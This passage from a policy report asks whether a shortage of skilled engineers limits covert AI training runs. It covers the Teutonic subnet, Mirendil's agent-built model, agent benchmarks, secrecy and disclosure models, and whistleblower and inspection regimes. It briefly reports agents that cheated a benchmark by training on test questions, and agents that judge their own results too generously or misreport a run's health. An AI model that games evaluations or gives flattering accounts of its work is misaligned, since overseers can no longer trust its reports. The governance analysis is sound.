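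Steeves himself took over, and he already knew the work. Will Squires, who runs other subnets, said in The TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* that Steeves had funded the original project, written its first payment rules and hired its first staff. Squires was defending Steeves in the dispute, but Steeves also claimed to have written the original mechanism. His takeover therefore can't show what a team could do from publications alone.

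The new team didn't use Covenant's training method either. The TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* describes a complete rebuild within four days, under the name Teutonic ("Const" is Steeves's online name). Steeves called the old system limited because it forced everyone to use the same hardware. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* instead reports that participants restarted the subnet from Covenant's open code. Both accounts could be true if the participants first revived the old software and Steeves then replaced it.

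Participants trained one model together under Covenant, but under Teutonic they compete. Each downloads the current best model, trains it alone by any method and submits the result. The system then compares the two models on the same passages of text. The submitted model becomes the starting point for the next round only if a statistical test shows, with 99.9 percent confidence, that its loss is lower by more than a set amount, normally 0.0015.

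Having each participant train the whole model alone removes most of the engineering that makes multi-site training hard. Participants don't have to synchronize replicas, tune an outer optimizer or compress the data they exchange, and one who drops out doesn't affect the others. But only one participant's work is kept each round. In the main contest, 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded, so about nine in ten added nothing to the final model. Each participant also needs enough hardware to train the whole model, which becomes a serious obstacle as the model grows.

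Steeves set a goal of a trillion parameters, 14 times the size of Covenant-72B, and BlockEden.xyz reported that the run would take place in the second half of May. The public record shows much smaller models:

| Date in 2026 | Model on Subnet 3 | Parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Finished |
| 13 April | First Teutonic model | 0.9 billion | Contest begun |
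| April | Next Teutonic model | 3.3 billion | Contest begun |
| 2 May | Model that reuses its layers | 24 billion | Announced |
| 10 August | Teutonic-I | 8.6 billion | Finished |
| 25 August | Teutonic-II | 110 billion | Not yet trained |

The TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days* describes the April step, and its *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* describes the 24-billion-parameter plan. In mid-May, The TAO Daily (2026) also reported that the subnet had proved it could train models of more than 80 billion parameters. That report is hard to reconcile with the model the team released three months later, which was about a tenth of that size.

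Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports a score of 75.3 percent on MMLU, compared with 67.1 for Covenant-72B. That is surprisingly high for a 10-billion-parameter model after a 70-day contest. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored about 67 after training on roughly 15 trillion tokens. Participants may have found very good data, or they may have trained on text that resembled the tests. Dendrite Holdings has not documented any check for such overlap, and nobody has independently reproduced the scores.

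Dendrite Holdings has not said which weights the contest began with. If participants started from a model that someone else had trained, the hardest part of the work was already done. The rising score would then mostly reflect skill at improving a model, which is much more common than skill at pretraining a large one.

The trillion-parameter run had not happened by late August. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a user-uploaded copy, describes the next model as having random weights and no pretraining. Even if that model has since been trained successfully, it is about a ninth of the promised size. It also needs only about a tenth as much compute per token as Covenant-72B, because it has 7.3 billion parameters active per token, while Covenant-72B used all 72 billion.

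The takeover suggests that the people who left were hard to replace. By late August the subnet had not trained another model as large as theirs, even though their method was public, participants had a financial reason to continue, and the new leader wanted to beat their record. But Steeves had rejected the method as too restrictive, and may never have tried to repeat the run. Whether a team with no ties to Covenant could train a 72-billion-parameter model from its papers and code remains untested.

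## Whether AI agents can replace experienced training engineers

If AI agents can read the papers, adapt the code and fix the bugs, a new team may not need experienced training engineers. In October 2026 the Silicon Valley startup Mirendil reported pretraining a large model in roughly this way, with one researcher directing the agents. This is the strongest recent challenge to the claim that engineering talent limits covert training, though the project avoided some of the hardest parts of a covert run.

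### How one researcher trained Mirendil-Base

*Pretraining at scale without a pretraining team*, which Mirendil published on 22 October, reports that one researcher working with AI agents built Mirendil-Base, a coding model with between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters, in three and a half months. The compute cost less than $10 million, which according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) covers the agents' usage, data processing, preliminary experiments and the final pretraining run. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), puts the usual team for a model of this size at several dozen people or more. OpenAI's staff guessed that GPT-4 would take five to ten people, even with all of OpenAI's own code.

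Mirendil deliberately gave its agents a difficult start. According to 杨 (2026), in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, the project began with an empty code repository and general-purpose libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. The company ruled out existing pretraining frameworks and inherited code, so the agents had to write the training infrastructure, training algorithms and data pipeline themselves, although they could use popular open-source projects as examples. All the data came from public sources such as GitHub and the open web, and none of it was synthetic or copied from another model's answers. Most newcomers would have an easier start because they could download a free training program that already works.

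The agents wrote more than 99 percent of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed failures. The researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, and stepped in when necessary. But the agents' share of the code is a poor measure of their share of the skill, because a researcher who writes almost no code can still save a project by rejecting a misleading result.

To judge the model, Mirendil measured how well it predicted the code in seven outside repositories published after its training. The scores are in bits per byte, the average amount of information the model lacks about each byte of text, so lower is better. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) gives these results:

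| Model | Bits per byte | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.193 | post-trained |
| Mirendil-Base | 0.222 | base |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.242 | post-trained |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.243 | base |
| Nemotron-550B-Base | 0.247 | base |

Post-training turns a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant, and can make its predictions worse. The fairest comparisons are therefore with DeepSeek's and Nvidia's base models, whose scores Mirendil-Base beat by about 9 and 10 percent. But those are general models, and Mirendil-Base specializes in code. Predicting code well also doesn't prove that a model can fix a program.

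Better training methods may explain Mirendil's low cost. In September, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reported matching DeepSeek's base model with about $0.5 million of compute and clearly beating it with about $4 million. Magic credits its training recipe for these results. Mirendil's small team was more unusual than its low cost.

Magic's prices also allow a rough estimate of the size of Mirendil's run. Magic put the $0.5 million run at about half the compute of GPT-3, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the $4 million run at ten times that. At the second price, $10 million would buy

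(10 / 4) × 1.6 × 10^24 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The final run used only part of the budget, so it was probably well below the European threshold of 10^25 operations, although cheaper chips or more efficient software could have provided more compute for the same money. When Mirendil published the report, a larger model was about 80 percent through training and a still larger one about 19 percent. If similarly small teams finish those models, the case against engineering talent as a limit will be stronger.

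### What the company already had

The researcher had experienced colleagues at Mirendil. Its chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, and co-founder Harsh Mehta worked on mathematics and coding for Gemini at Google DeepMind, then moved to Anthropic, where Mehta led an effort to automate AI research. Kleiner Perkins' *mirendil building the system that builds systems*, a page by one of the company's investors, lists pretraining among their work on Gemini. Another founder came from xAI, and a fourth had been a student researcher at OpenAI. A researcher at such a company can ask for advice that a newcomer would struggle to get.

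Mirendil also has its own platform for running agents, which it says can coordinate hundreds of them for days, and it rents compute from Google Cloud. The count of one researcher presumably leaves out the people who built the platform and the technicians who kept the data centre running. If the company's account is right, agents did engineering that would have kept dozens of people busy, so 凤凰网's conclusion that the project has barely lowered the barrier to entry seems too dismissive. But nobody has yet shown that a researcher without expert colleagues could do the same.

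Published accounts of the Mirendil-Base project don't mention training across several sites. A run of this size wouldn't need it; Marin planned one of comparable size on fewer than 800 chips. Mirendil-Base is therefore evidence about conventional pretraining, and agents may find it harder or easier to merge replicas over slow links.

### Writing and tuning the training code

The best agents can now build a small training system that outperforms published ones. For *Singularity-Bench* (2026), Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues gave 11 agents six AI development tasks. Each agent combined one of seven models with one of two harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and run commands. The agents had simple starting code, no internet access and 4 to 12 hours per task. Zhou and colleagues compared the results with those of established human-built systems on the same hardware.

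In the pretraining task, an agent had 12 hours on four Nvidia GB300 chips to train the best language model it could from 8 million web documents. The agent chose the model's size and design, the optimizer and the number format. The table shows the best result on each task, which always came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the best result from an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download.

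| Task | Measure | Human-built system | Opus 5.5 | Best open-weight result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Perplexity (lower is better) | 14.17 | 12.77 | 13.60 |
| Mid-training | Accuracy | 0.175 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| Reinforcement learning | Share of tasks solved | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0.442 |
| Serving a model to users | Simulated income per chip-hour | $8.18 | $11.52 | $0.75 |
| Building a coding harness | Average score | 0.438 | 0.468 | 0.421 |
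| Managing a cluster | Speed and completion of requests | 0.460 | 0.510 | 0.469 |

In the mid-training task, an agent trains an existing model further on selected text so that the model learns more from later reinforcement learning. Opus 5.5's large lead on this task accounts for much of its overall advantage. Its scores averaged 1.25 times those of the human-built systems across all six tasks, and about 1.14 times across the five tasks other than mid-training.

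The human baseline for pretraining was the published recipe for OLMo 2, an open model with about a billion parameters, not an engineer doing the same task. Four of the 11 agents beat this baseline, and the cheapest of them used about $5 worth of model access. However, OLMo 2's designers did not tune the recipe for a 12-hour session on four new chips, while the agents could adjust everything to those conditions. An expert with the same 12 hours might also have beaten it.

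Agents have also made progress at designing optimizers, which matters for multi-site training because the outer optimizer causes many of its problems. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* describes 153 unattended runs by 18 models in a contest to improve the optimizer of a small language model. The best, Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7 percent of the gap between the starting point and the human record in 8.7 days. Judging by the published scores, it had closed only about 41 percent after the first 24 hours. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3, closed about 52 percent.

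An engineer choosing DiLoCo's outer learning rate does similar work, changing a setting, running a short trial and comparing the loss. Agents are well suited to this because every trial returns a number. If a run diverges within its first thousand steps, an agent can notice early and try something else, but a poor setting that only raises the final loss would be much harder to spot. Nobody has published a test of agents on this task with many replicas.

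Agents are less reliable when a program has to be exactly right. ProgramBench tests whether they can recreate software from the compiled program and its documentation. EconoTimes reports that Opus 5.5 passed at least 95 percent of the tests on 70.5 percent of the tasks, but fully solved only 18.5 percent. In May the best model had reached 95 percent on 3 percent of the tasks, and no model had fully solved any. Progress is fast, but a training program that passes 95 percent of its tests may still contain a bug that damages the model without being noticed.

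### Watching a run and finding rare faults

Routine monitoring needs little skill even without agents, because ordinary software already detects most crashes and restarts the run. Agents can also read error messages and repair code. *Technical primer*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published on 30 November, lists fixing research infrastructure among the jobs AI companies already give to agents.

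Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether an agent could carry out open-ended research without help, including keeping its own experiments running. They gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of computing credit to research a question from each of two new papers. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, reports that the system ran hundreds of experiments within days and did not get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. A pretraining run lasts much longer, but most of that time requires no decisions. The study did not test monitoring, but it suggests that agents could watch a conventional run if somebody is available when they fail.

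Small benchmarks can hardly test whether agents can handle rare faults. Singularity-Bench's pretraining task uses 48 chip-hours, so at Meta's rate of about one interruption per 50,000 chip-hours, an agent would have roughly a 0.1 percent chance of encountering a hardware failure. None of the other five tasks measures fault diagnosis either.

Mirendil's agents had more opportunity to deal with interruptions. A run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP on chips sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would take about 2.8 million chip-hours and might be interrupted around 55 times. If the causes were similar to those at Meta, about three of these interruptions would involve silent or numerical errors. Newer chips finish sooner, so the real numbers were probably lower. The agents may have dealt with dozens of ordinary crashes, and perhaps with one or two of the faults that take Meta's engineers days to trace.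 Much of their work must have been diagnosing coding mistakes during small experiments, which is considerably easier.

The Princeton study suggests one reason agents might do badly with rare faults. The system in the study settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't backtrack when a method failed and judged its own results too generously. OpenAI's engineers would have missed the GPT-4.5 bug if they had stopped at the explanation most of them favored.

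Agents have advantages here too. Hundreds of them could each investigate a different explanation, including unpopular ones. They can read far more logs than a person can. Mirendil says that Fern, a model it developed from Mirendil-Base, accepts up to 10 million tokens at once, enough for several days of records. MoveTheNeedle.news points out that a model that accepts this much text may not reliably find the relevant line in it.

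AI agents' ability to diagnose rare faults in a large training run is unproven, but testing it directly would be fairly simple. Engineers at Meta and elsewhere already cause faults on purpose to test their software, so someone could give agents the logs from similar experiments and count how often they find the cause.

### Choosing what to trust

A covert operator that relied on agents would still need someone to judge whether the agents' results were sound. Mirendil left this job to its researcher, and AISI describes a similar arrangement at AI companies, where people set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

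Agents have done poorly in tests of independent research. In the Princeton study, an agent worked on the research questions of two papers, and the researchers who wrote them rated its work 2 and 1 out of 6. Some other experts thought tighter controls on the system would have solved part of the problem, and the system used an older model than Opus 5.5. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested invention more strictly by asking agents to find a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

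These results matter more for a company trying to lead the field than for one trying to catch up. An operator that copies a published recipe doesn't have to invent a better one, but it does have to notice when the recipe isn't working, and weaker agents often don't. In Singularity-Bench's mid-training task, four of the 11 agents left the model worse off than if they had skipped mid-training and gone straight to reinforcement learning. Opus 5.5 nearly doubled the accuracy of the human-built system on the same task, although it could not see the tests and had to judge its choices with its own experiments. The best agents can therefore exercise this kind of judgment, at least on a small scale and over 12 hours.

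Epoch AI tested models on a broader set of jobs, including planning research projects, writing short articles and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it expects of its own staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65 percent. A month later, the follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82, but none of the six models met the full standard on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

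Those tasks are not training engineering, so the scores don't transfer directly, but the weaknesses would matter in a long training run. An agent that prefers its own first attempt might keep a bad learning rate for days, and one that misses the key finding might report that every machine is healthy and overlook a falling test score.

Agents can also cheat. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, describes an earlier benchmark in which agents had to improve a base model, and some of them trained it on the test questions. An inexperienced manager would see an excellent score and might not notice the cheating. Agents also improved quickly on this benchmark. The best agent scored 9.9 percent in September 2025 and 23.2 percent some months later, though human teams scored 51.1 percent. In Singularity-Bench's reinforcement-learning task, which is different but related, the three agents built on closed models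 were statistically level with the human-built system.

Agents are reducing the number of experts a training run needs much faster than they are removing the need for experts altogether. A single capable researcher might now be enough for the conventional part of a run, whereas under the talent thesis, this work would need a large specialist team. One such person is far easier to find than a hundred, and a smaller team has fewer people who could disclose the project.

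### Hosted and open-weight agents

The companies that sell the strongest models run them on their own computers, so they can monitor use, refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone who used a hosted agent to run a covert project would also leave records that an authority could later demand from the company.

That safeguard has limits. Most work on a covert run would be ordinary engineering, such as speeding up a program or investigating a crash, and thousands of legitimate customers ask for the same help. A hosting company would usually need to know the customer's identity and the size of the run to have grounds for suspicion. A large company or a state could also have strong models of its own.

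An operator can run open-weight models on its own machines without going through an outside company, and the developer cannot withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. The extra hardware is modest compared with a large training cluster. In one Singularity-Bench task, a 320-billion-parameter model served 16 coding sessions at once on four chips.

Agents using open-weight models are still clearly weaker than those using closed models. In Singularity-Bench, they averaged 0.53 of the human-built systems' performance, compared with 1.01 for closed-model agents, and produced all eight failed submissions. Their results were also erratic. Kimi K3 beat the human-built system at pretraining with one harness and fell just short with the other.

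However, the averages understate what the best open-weight models can do. Taking the strongest open-weight result for each task gives an average of about 0.80, the same as Claude Opus 5, a closed model. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from one task, serving a model to users, which pretraining doesn't require. Without that task, the open-weight average rises to about 0.95. This method overstates open-weight performance, because an operator would not know in advance which agent would do best on each task, but the gap still seems small for much of the work a training run needs.

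Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model performs about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. If the same delay applies to training, it suggests roughly when Mirendil's method could spread. The project ran from about early July to October 2026. If the closed models available at the start were good enough, comparable open-weight models would arrive in January or February 2027. If the project depended on improvements made while it was running, they would arrive in April or May.

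This estimate could be too short, because Mirendil may have relied on its own models or on its agent platform, which an outsider would have to replace, and because the delay may be longer for training than for cybersecurity. It could also be too long, because an operator willing to use existing training programs would need less from its agents than Mirendil did. Either way, a shortage of people who can write and tune training code seems likely to be a barrier for months rather than years.

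The need for someone who can diagnose a strange fault or reject a false result may last longer, but nobody has measured it well enough to predict when it will end. The evaluation group METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that measurement is also getting harder. An authority that relied on this skill shortage might not learn that the shortage had ended until somebody had completed a covert training run.

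## How secrecy affects hiring, team size and the risk of disclosure

Even if a covert run needs only a few experts, its operator has to find people it can trust. Secrecy limits whom the operator can hire and cuts the team off from outside help. It may also fail, because anyone who knows about the run can report it.

### Recruiting for work that nobody can discuss

Evidence on hiring for covert training must come from lawful AI projects and from secret projects in other fields. A covert employer would clearly struggle to hire the most sought-after engineers. As supporters of the talent thesis point out, the best engineers already have well-paid, lawful jobs. Some are reportedly too rich already for a high salary to tempt them, and covert work would also carry a legal risk. But an employer could look beyond the few hundred people with frontier experience across sites. Universities and public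 laboratories also employ people who train large models, presumably for much lower pay, and a large company could use engineers it already has. Pay is therefore a bigger obstacle for a startup or a small group.

The claim that recruiters cannot describe the work is weaker. The engineering in a covert run is much like that in a lawful one, and companies routinely keep their training plans confidential, so a vague job description is not unusual. Governments have also recruited for work they could not explain. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom were told nothing about its purpose. However, its recruiters could appeal to wartime patriotism, and respected physicists could privately persuade their colleagues to join. A company hiding a run from a regulator would have no similar cause to appeal to.

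A ban on publishing probably does little to hurt hiring at the large companies. OpenAI and Google disclose very little about how they train across sites, yet they still employ many of the field's leading engineers. Startups depend more on publicity. Covenant AI and Prime Intellect needed outsiders to contribute machines, and their published results helped show that the projects were real.

Losing outside help is a more serious problem. The teams behind INTELLECT-1, Marin and Domyn's models all had such help. They might have succeeded without it, and a covert team could still read every published fix. A supplier that replaces failed chips for thousands of customers also has little reason to ask what each one is training. The loss would matter most if a team's software or mix of chips were so unusual that nobody had published a solution to its problems. AI agents can make up for some of the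 lost help, since one researcher has already used them to pretrain a large model.

### Who knows that a run is covert

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) argues that spreading a run over more sites takes more people to install and maintain the machines, and that any of them might report it. How much each person adds to the risk depends on what they know. A technician who replaces parts in one building may not know that the machines belong to a larger run. An engineer may know everything about the run except whether the company has notified the European Commission. In that case, only a few managers and lawyers might know about the violation.

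Under a treaty that capped the size of training runs, anyone who knew how large a run was would also know whether it broke the rules. Reporting laws could have a similar effect if the authority published a list of the runs reported to it, because engineers could then check whether their employer had reported the run they were working on.

### Estimating the chance of disclosure

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. The aim was to show that alleged hoaxes, such as faked Moon landings, would have involved too many people to stay hidden. Suppose N people know the secret, and each has a probability p of exposing it in any one year, deliberately or by accident. If N stays the same, the probability of exposure within t years is

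P = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here (1 − p)^N is the chance that nobody exposes the secret in a given year, so the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person does. The formula treats that chance as a steady yearly rate.

Take a run that has to stay secret for two years, with an invented 1 percent yearly chance of disclosure per person. For a team of 10,

P = 1 − exp(−2 × [1 − 0.99^10]) = 1 − exp(−0.191) = 17 percent

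and for a team of 100,

P = 1 − exp(−2 × [1 − 0.99^100]) = 1 − exp(−1.268) = 72 percent

On these figures, a small team has a good chance of keeping the secret and a large one probably doesn't. But the answer depends almost entirely on p, and Grimes's own estimates are far lower than 1 percent. They come from three real secrets:

| Secret | People | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly chance per person |
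|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.000409% |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.000420% |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time each secret came out, and solved the formula for p. Putting the lowest and highest estimates into the two-year example gives very different results:

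| Yearly chance per person | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (invented) | 17% | 72% | 86% |
| 0.0245% (FBI) | 0.5% | 4.7% | 35% |
| 0.000409% (PRISM) | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.8% |

With the PRISM figure, a team of 100 would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being exposed. About 25,000 people would have to know the secret before the risk matched that of ten people who each had a 1 percent chance of revealing it.

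The low figures come largely from how Grimes counted people. The 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, although far fewer probably knew about the programme. Grimes deliberately chose high counts to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. If only 300 people knew, the same method gives each person a yearly chance of disclosing the secret of about 0.04 percent, and the two-year risk for a team of 100 rises from 0.08 percent to about 8 percent. The FBI figure counts 500 forensic staff, but only 28 of them analysed hair, the work at the centre of the scandal. Counting just those 28 raises the yearly chance per person to 0.44 percent and the two-year risk for a team of 100 to about 51 percent.

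There is also a bias in the other direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out, and that nobody can count those still hidden. If many secrets last, the true chance of disclosure is lower than these cases suggest. Grimes acknowledged the problem but thought his generous headcounts more than offset it. Three cases are too few to tell whether he was right, especially when their estimates differ by a factor of 60. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) added no new cases and reused the lowest estimate.

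The formula also gave wrong results for groups that shrink over time. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes's curves for such groups showed the total chance of exposure falling as years passed, which is impossible because exposure cannot be undone. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the fixed yearly rate with one that the model adds up as the group changes. The results for groups of constant size, including those above, did not change. For a covert run, N should include former staff, since people who leave still know what they worked on.

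Even for a constant group, Grimes's formula underestimates the risk when a large team is prone to leaks. If each of 100 people has a 1 percent chance of disclosing the secret each year, the chance that at least one does so within two years is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 percent. The formula gives 72 percent because it caps expected exposures at one a year, however many people know. For ten people the two methods nearly agree, at 18 and 17 percent.

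People's willingness to talk also changes over time, which is why the online magazine Little Atoms criticized the assumption of a constant p. An engineer might stay silent for a year and then report the run after an argument with a manager. Colleagues also influence one another, so their decisions are not independent.

A report does not always lead to exposure, either. Frederic Whitehurst, the FBI scientist who revealed the forensic scandal, wrote hundreds of letters to superiors before it became public. In the Tuskegee case, people had raised ethical objections years before the press reported the story, and the researchers had published their results in medical journals. According to the philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen quotes, none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing they exposed. But they worked at or for the organizations involved, as Hagen says, so a covert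 operator would have to worry about staff who discover the secret as well as those who already know it.

A secret may also need to last only a short time. If each member of a 100-person team had a 1 percent chance per year of disclosing it, the risk of disclosure over three months would be about 15 percent. Preparation lengthens that period, but disclosure after training has finished cannot undo the training. An authority could still punish the operator or try to stop it from using the model, though it might struggle to find every copy.

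### A secret cult and secret states

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how badly secret technical work can go even with money and trained scientists. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, when it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, and it spent millions of dollars on weapons programmes. Yet its biological weapons programme appears to have harmed nobody, despite several attempted attacks. The Center for a New American Security study *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws partly on interviews with former leaders of the cult.

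The head of that programme had trained in a neighbouring speciality. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, identifies a lack of tacit knowledge as an important weakness. Secrecy made this gap harder to fill, because the cult avoided established suppliers for fear that the authorities would trace its purchases. When police arrested three leaders over a land deal in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police did not know they existed.

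The cult's structure also distorted what its leaders knew. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), senior members exaggerated the progress of their projects to please the founder, Shoko Asahara. Richard Danzig, who led the study, called paranoia "an important disruptive factor" in such programmes. A covert training team could have a similar problem if nobody dared report that the model had stopped improving.

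The failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme has possible explanations besides secrecy and missing skill. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* puts more weight on the cult's paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere, which was a poor setting for scientific judgement. Bleek thinks bungling mattered as much as the difficulty of the work. The cult's chemical programme was also secret, yet it produced a weapon that killed people. Danzig explained the difference by saying that trained people could do the chemical work largely from written instructions, while the biological work required hands-on experience. Training a model falls somewhere between the two, because published code covers much of the work but diagnosing rare faults still takes practice. A well-run company could also avoid many of Aum's mistakes, so the case is only limited evidence that a shortage of engineering talent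 would constrain covert training.

Only about a dozen members of Aum's inner circle carried out the crimes themselves, so the cult did not need thousands of people to keep its secret. Bleek reports that other members often helped without knowing what they were part of, and that those who had committed crimes found it harder to leave. Neighbours complained about a smell from one of the cult's buildings, but police did not test the samples they took until after the subway attack.

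States have successfully completed much larger projects in secret. The Manhattan Project began in 1942, and the public learned its purpose only in August 1945, after the first bomb fell on Japan. Its scientists solved new problems under strict limits on what they could discuss. The secrecy was far from complete, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union. A rival government may therefore learn about a covert project long before the public does.

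PRISM stayed secret for about six years in peacetime, until Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a former liaison officer between the American military and the CIA, on how officials divided up secret plans so that one leak would reveal only part of them. States can also vet their staff, offer them lifelong careers and imprison those who talk. The contrast with Aum suggests that secrecy damages technical work much less when the organization doing it is large, stable and lawful in its own country.

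### Protecting and rewarding people who report

Whistleblower laws are meant to make each person who knows of a violation more likely to report it. In Grimes's model, increasing that chance from 0.1 to 1 percent a year would raise the two-year risk of disclosure for a team of 100 from 17 to 72 percent. Even modest protection could therefore matter, although no study has measured how much a particular law changes the chance.

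California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also bars contracts that would stop them from reporting. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the company's response.

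These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would usually exclude an engineer who keeps the chips running or a technician at a remote site. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. But SB 53 lets developers start training runs without announcing them, so an engineer could correctly report a run even though the company had broken no law. The Act also offers no reward for reporting, and an internal reporting channel is of limited use when senior managers are responsible for the concealment.

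The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill introduced in both chambers of Congress in 2025, would add a financial incentive to report illegal exports of AI chips by paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting fines. It would also protect them from retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, announced in 2026 that the Senate had passed the bill. To become law, it also needed House approval and the president's signature.

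The bill deals with smuggled chips, so it could expose a covert run that depended on illegal exports, but it would offer nothing to someone who reported a run on lawfully purchased chips. Rewarding people who report illegal runs would require a separate law, with fines large enough to make the reward worth the risk. New York's penalty for failing to file a statement is $1,000 a day, so even a 30 percent share of a full year's fines would be about $110,000, which is unlikely to tempt an engineer who earns several times that.

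Rewards can also attract false or exaggerated reports, and investigators need enough technical knowledge to tell an illegal run from several unrelated ones. Aum's neighbours and Whitehurst both gave the authorities useful information years before anyone acted on it.

### Interviewing staff, and the problem of states

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with a treaty. Some rely on chips or monitoring equipment, and others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. An inspector might ask engineers separately which runs they had worked on, how many chips each run had used and when, then compare their answers with one another and with the company's records. To keep an unreported run hidden, everyone involved would have to give the same explanation for the gaps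 it left.

Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, and say both have strong precedents. Most of the other methods they examined need years of research before anyone could use them. Interviews can also cover matters that chip records may not show, such as why a company assigned its best engineers to an unacknowledged project.

However, interviews are least reliable when inspectors would need them most, because a state that breaks a treaty can choose which experts inspectors meet, coach those experts on their answers and threaten their families. Whistleblower laws have a similar weakness, because one country cannot protect an engineer who lives and works in another unless the engineer can leave.

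In 2002 the United Nations Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. The following January the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that the scientists inspectors had asked to interview in Baghdad would speak only at a government office or with an Iraqi official present. Some people took their reluctance as evidence of hidden weapons, but investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion. Frightened scientists may refuse to talk even when their government is hiding nothing.

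Some states could go further and monitor AI researchers directly, by tracking who changes jobs, travels or stops publishing, but most of the people they flagged would be innocent. Suppose that 5 out of 1,000 experts are working on a covert run, and that a screening system flags 90 percent of them and 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 4 or 5 of the people involved and about 50 others, so roughly 11 out of every 12 suspects would be innocent. Researchers stop publishing for many ordinary reasons, such as taking a job at a company that keeps its work confidential.

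Monitoring can also be discriminatory. In 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that investigated many academics with links to China. The department ended the programme in 2022, after critics argued that it treated researchers of Chinese origin as suspects and discouraged legitimate collaboration. A similar programme for AI could drive experienced engineers out of the countries that regulate training, and make those who stay less willing to talk to officials. Baker and colleagues say that verification needs safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power. Interviews limited to declared projects, and voluntary reports with strong legal protection, intrude far less on innocent researchers.

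## Talent compared with chips and money, for different kinds of actor

Interviews and whistleblower rewards work by putting pressure on engineers, so they help most if engineers are the resource a covert operator would find hardest to replace. Epoch AI and Kryś et al. both think chips would usually run out first.

### The case that chips matter more

In its survey of decentralized training, Epoch AI expected engineers to manage a network of mixed, unreliable machines, though with serious effort. It was also optimistic that training could work over slow connections. It was less sure that such projects could gather enough chips. As of December 2025, the largest had used about a thousandth of the compute xAI used for its model Grok 4.

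The gap had been closing. The largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest conventional runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and closing it would take

log(1,000) / log(20 / 5) ≈ 5 years

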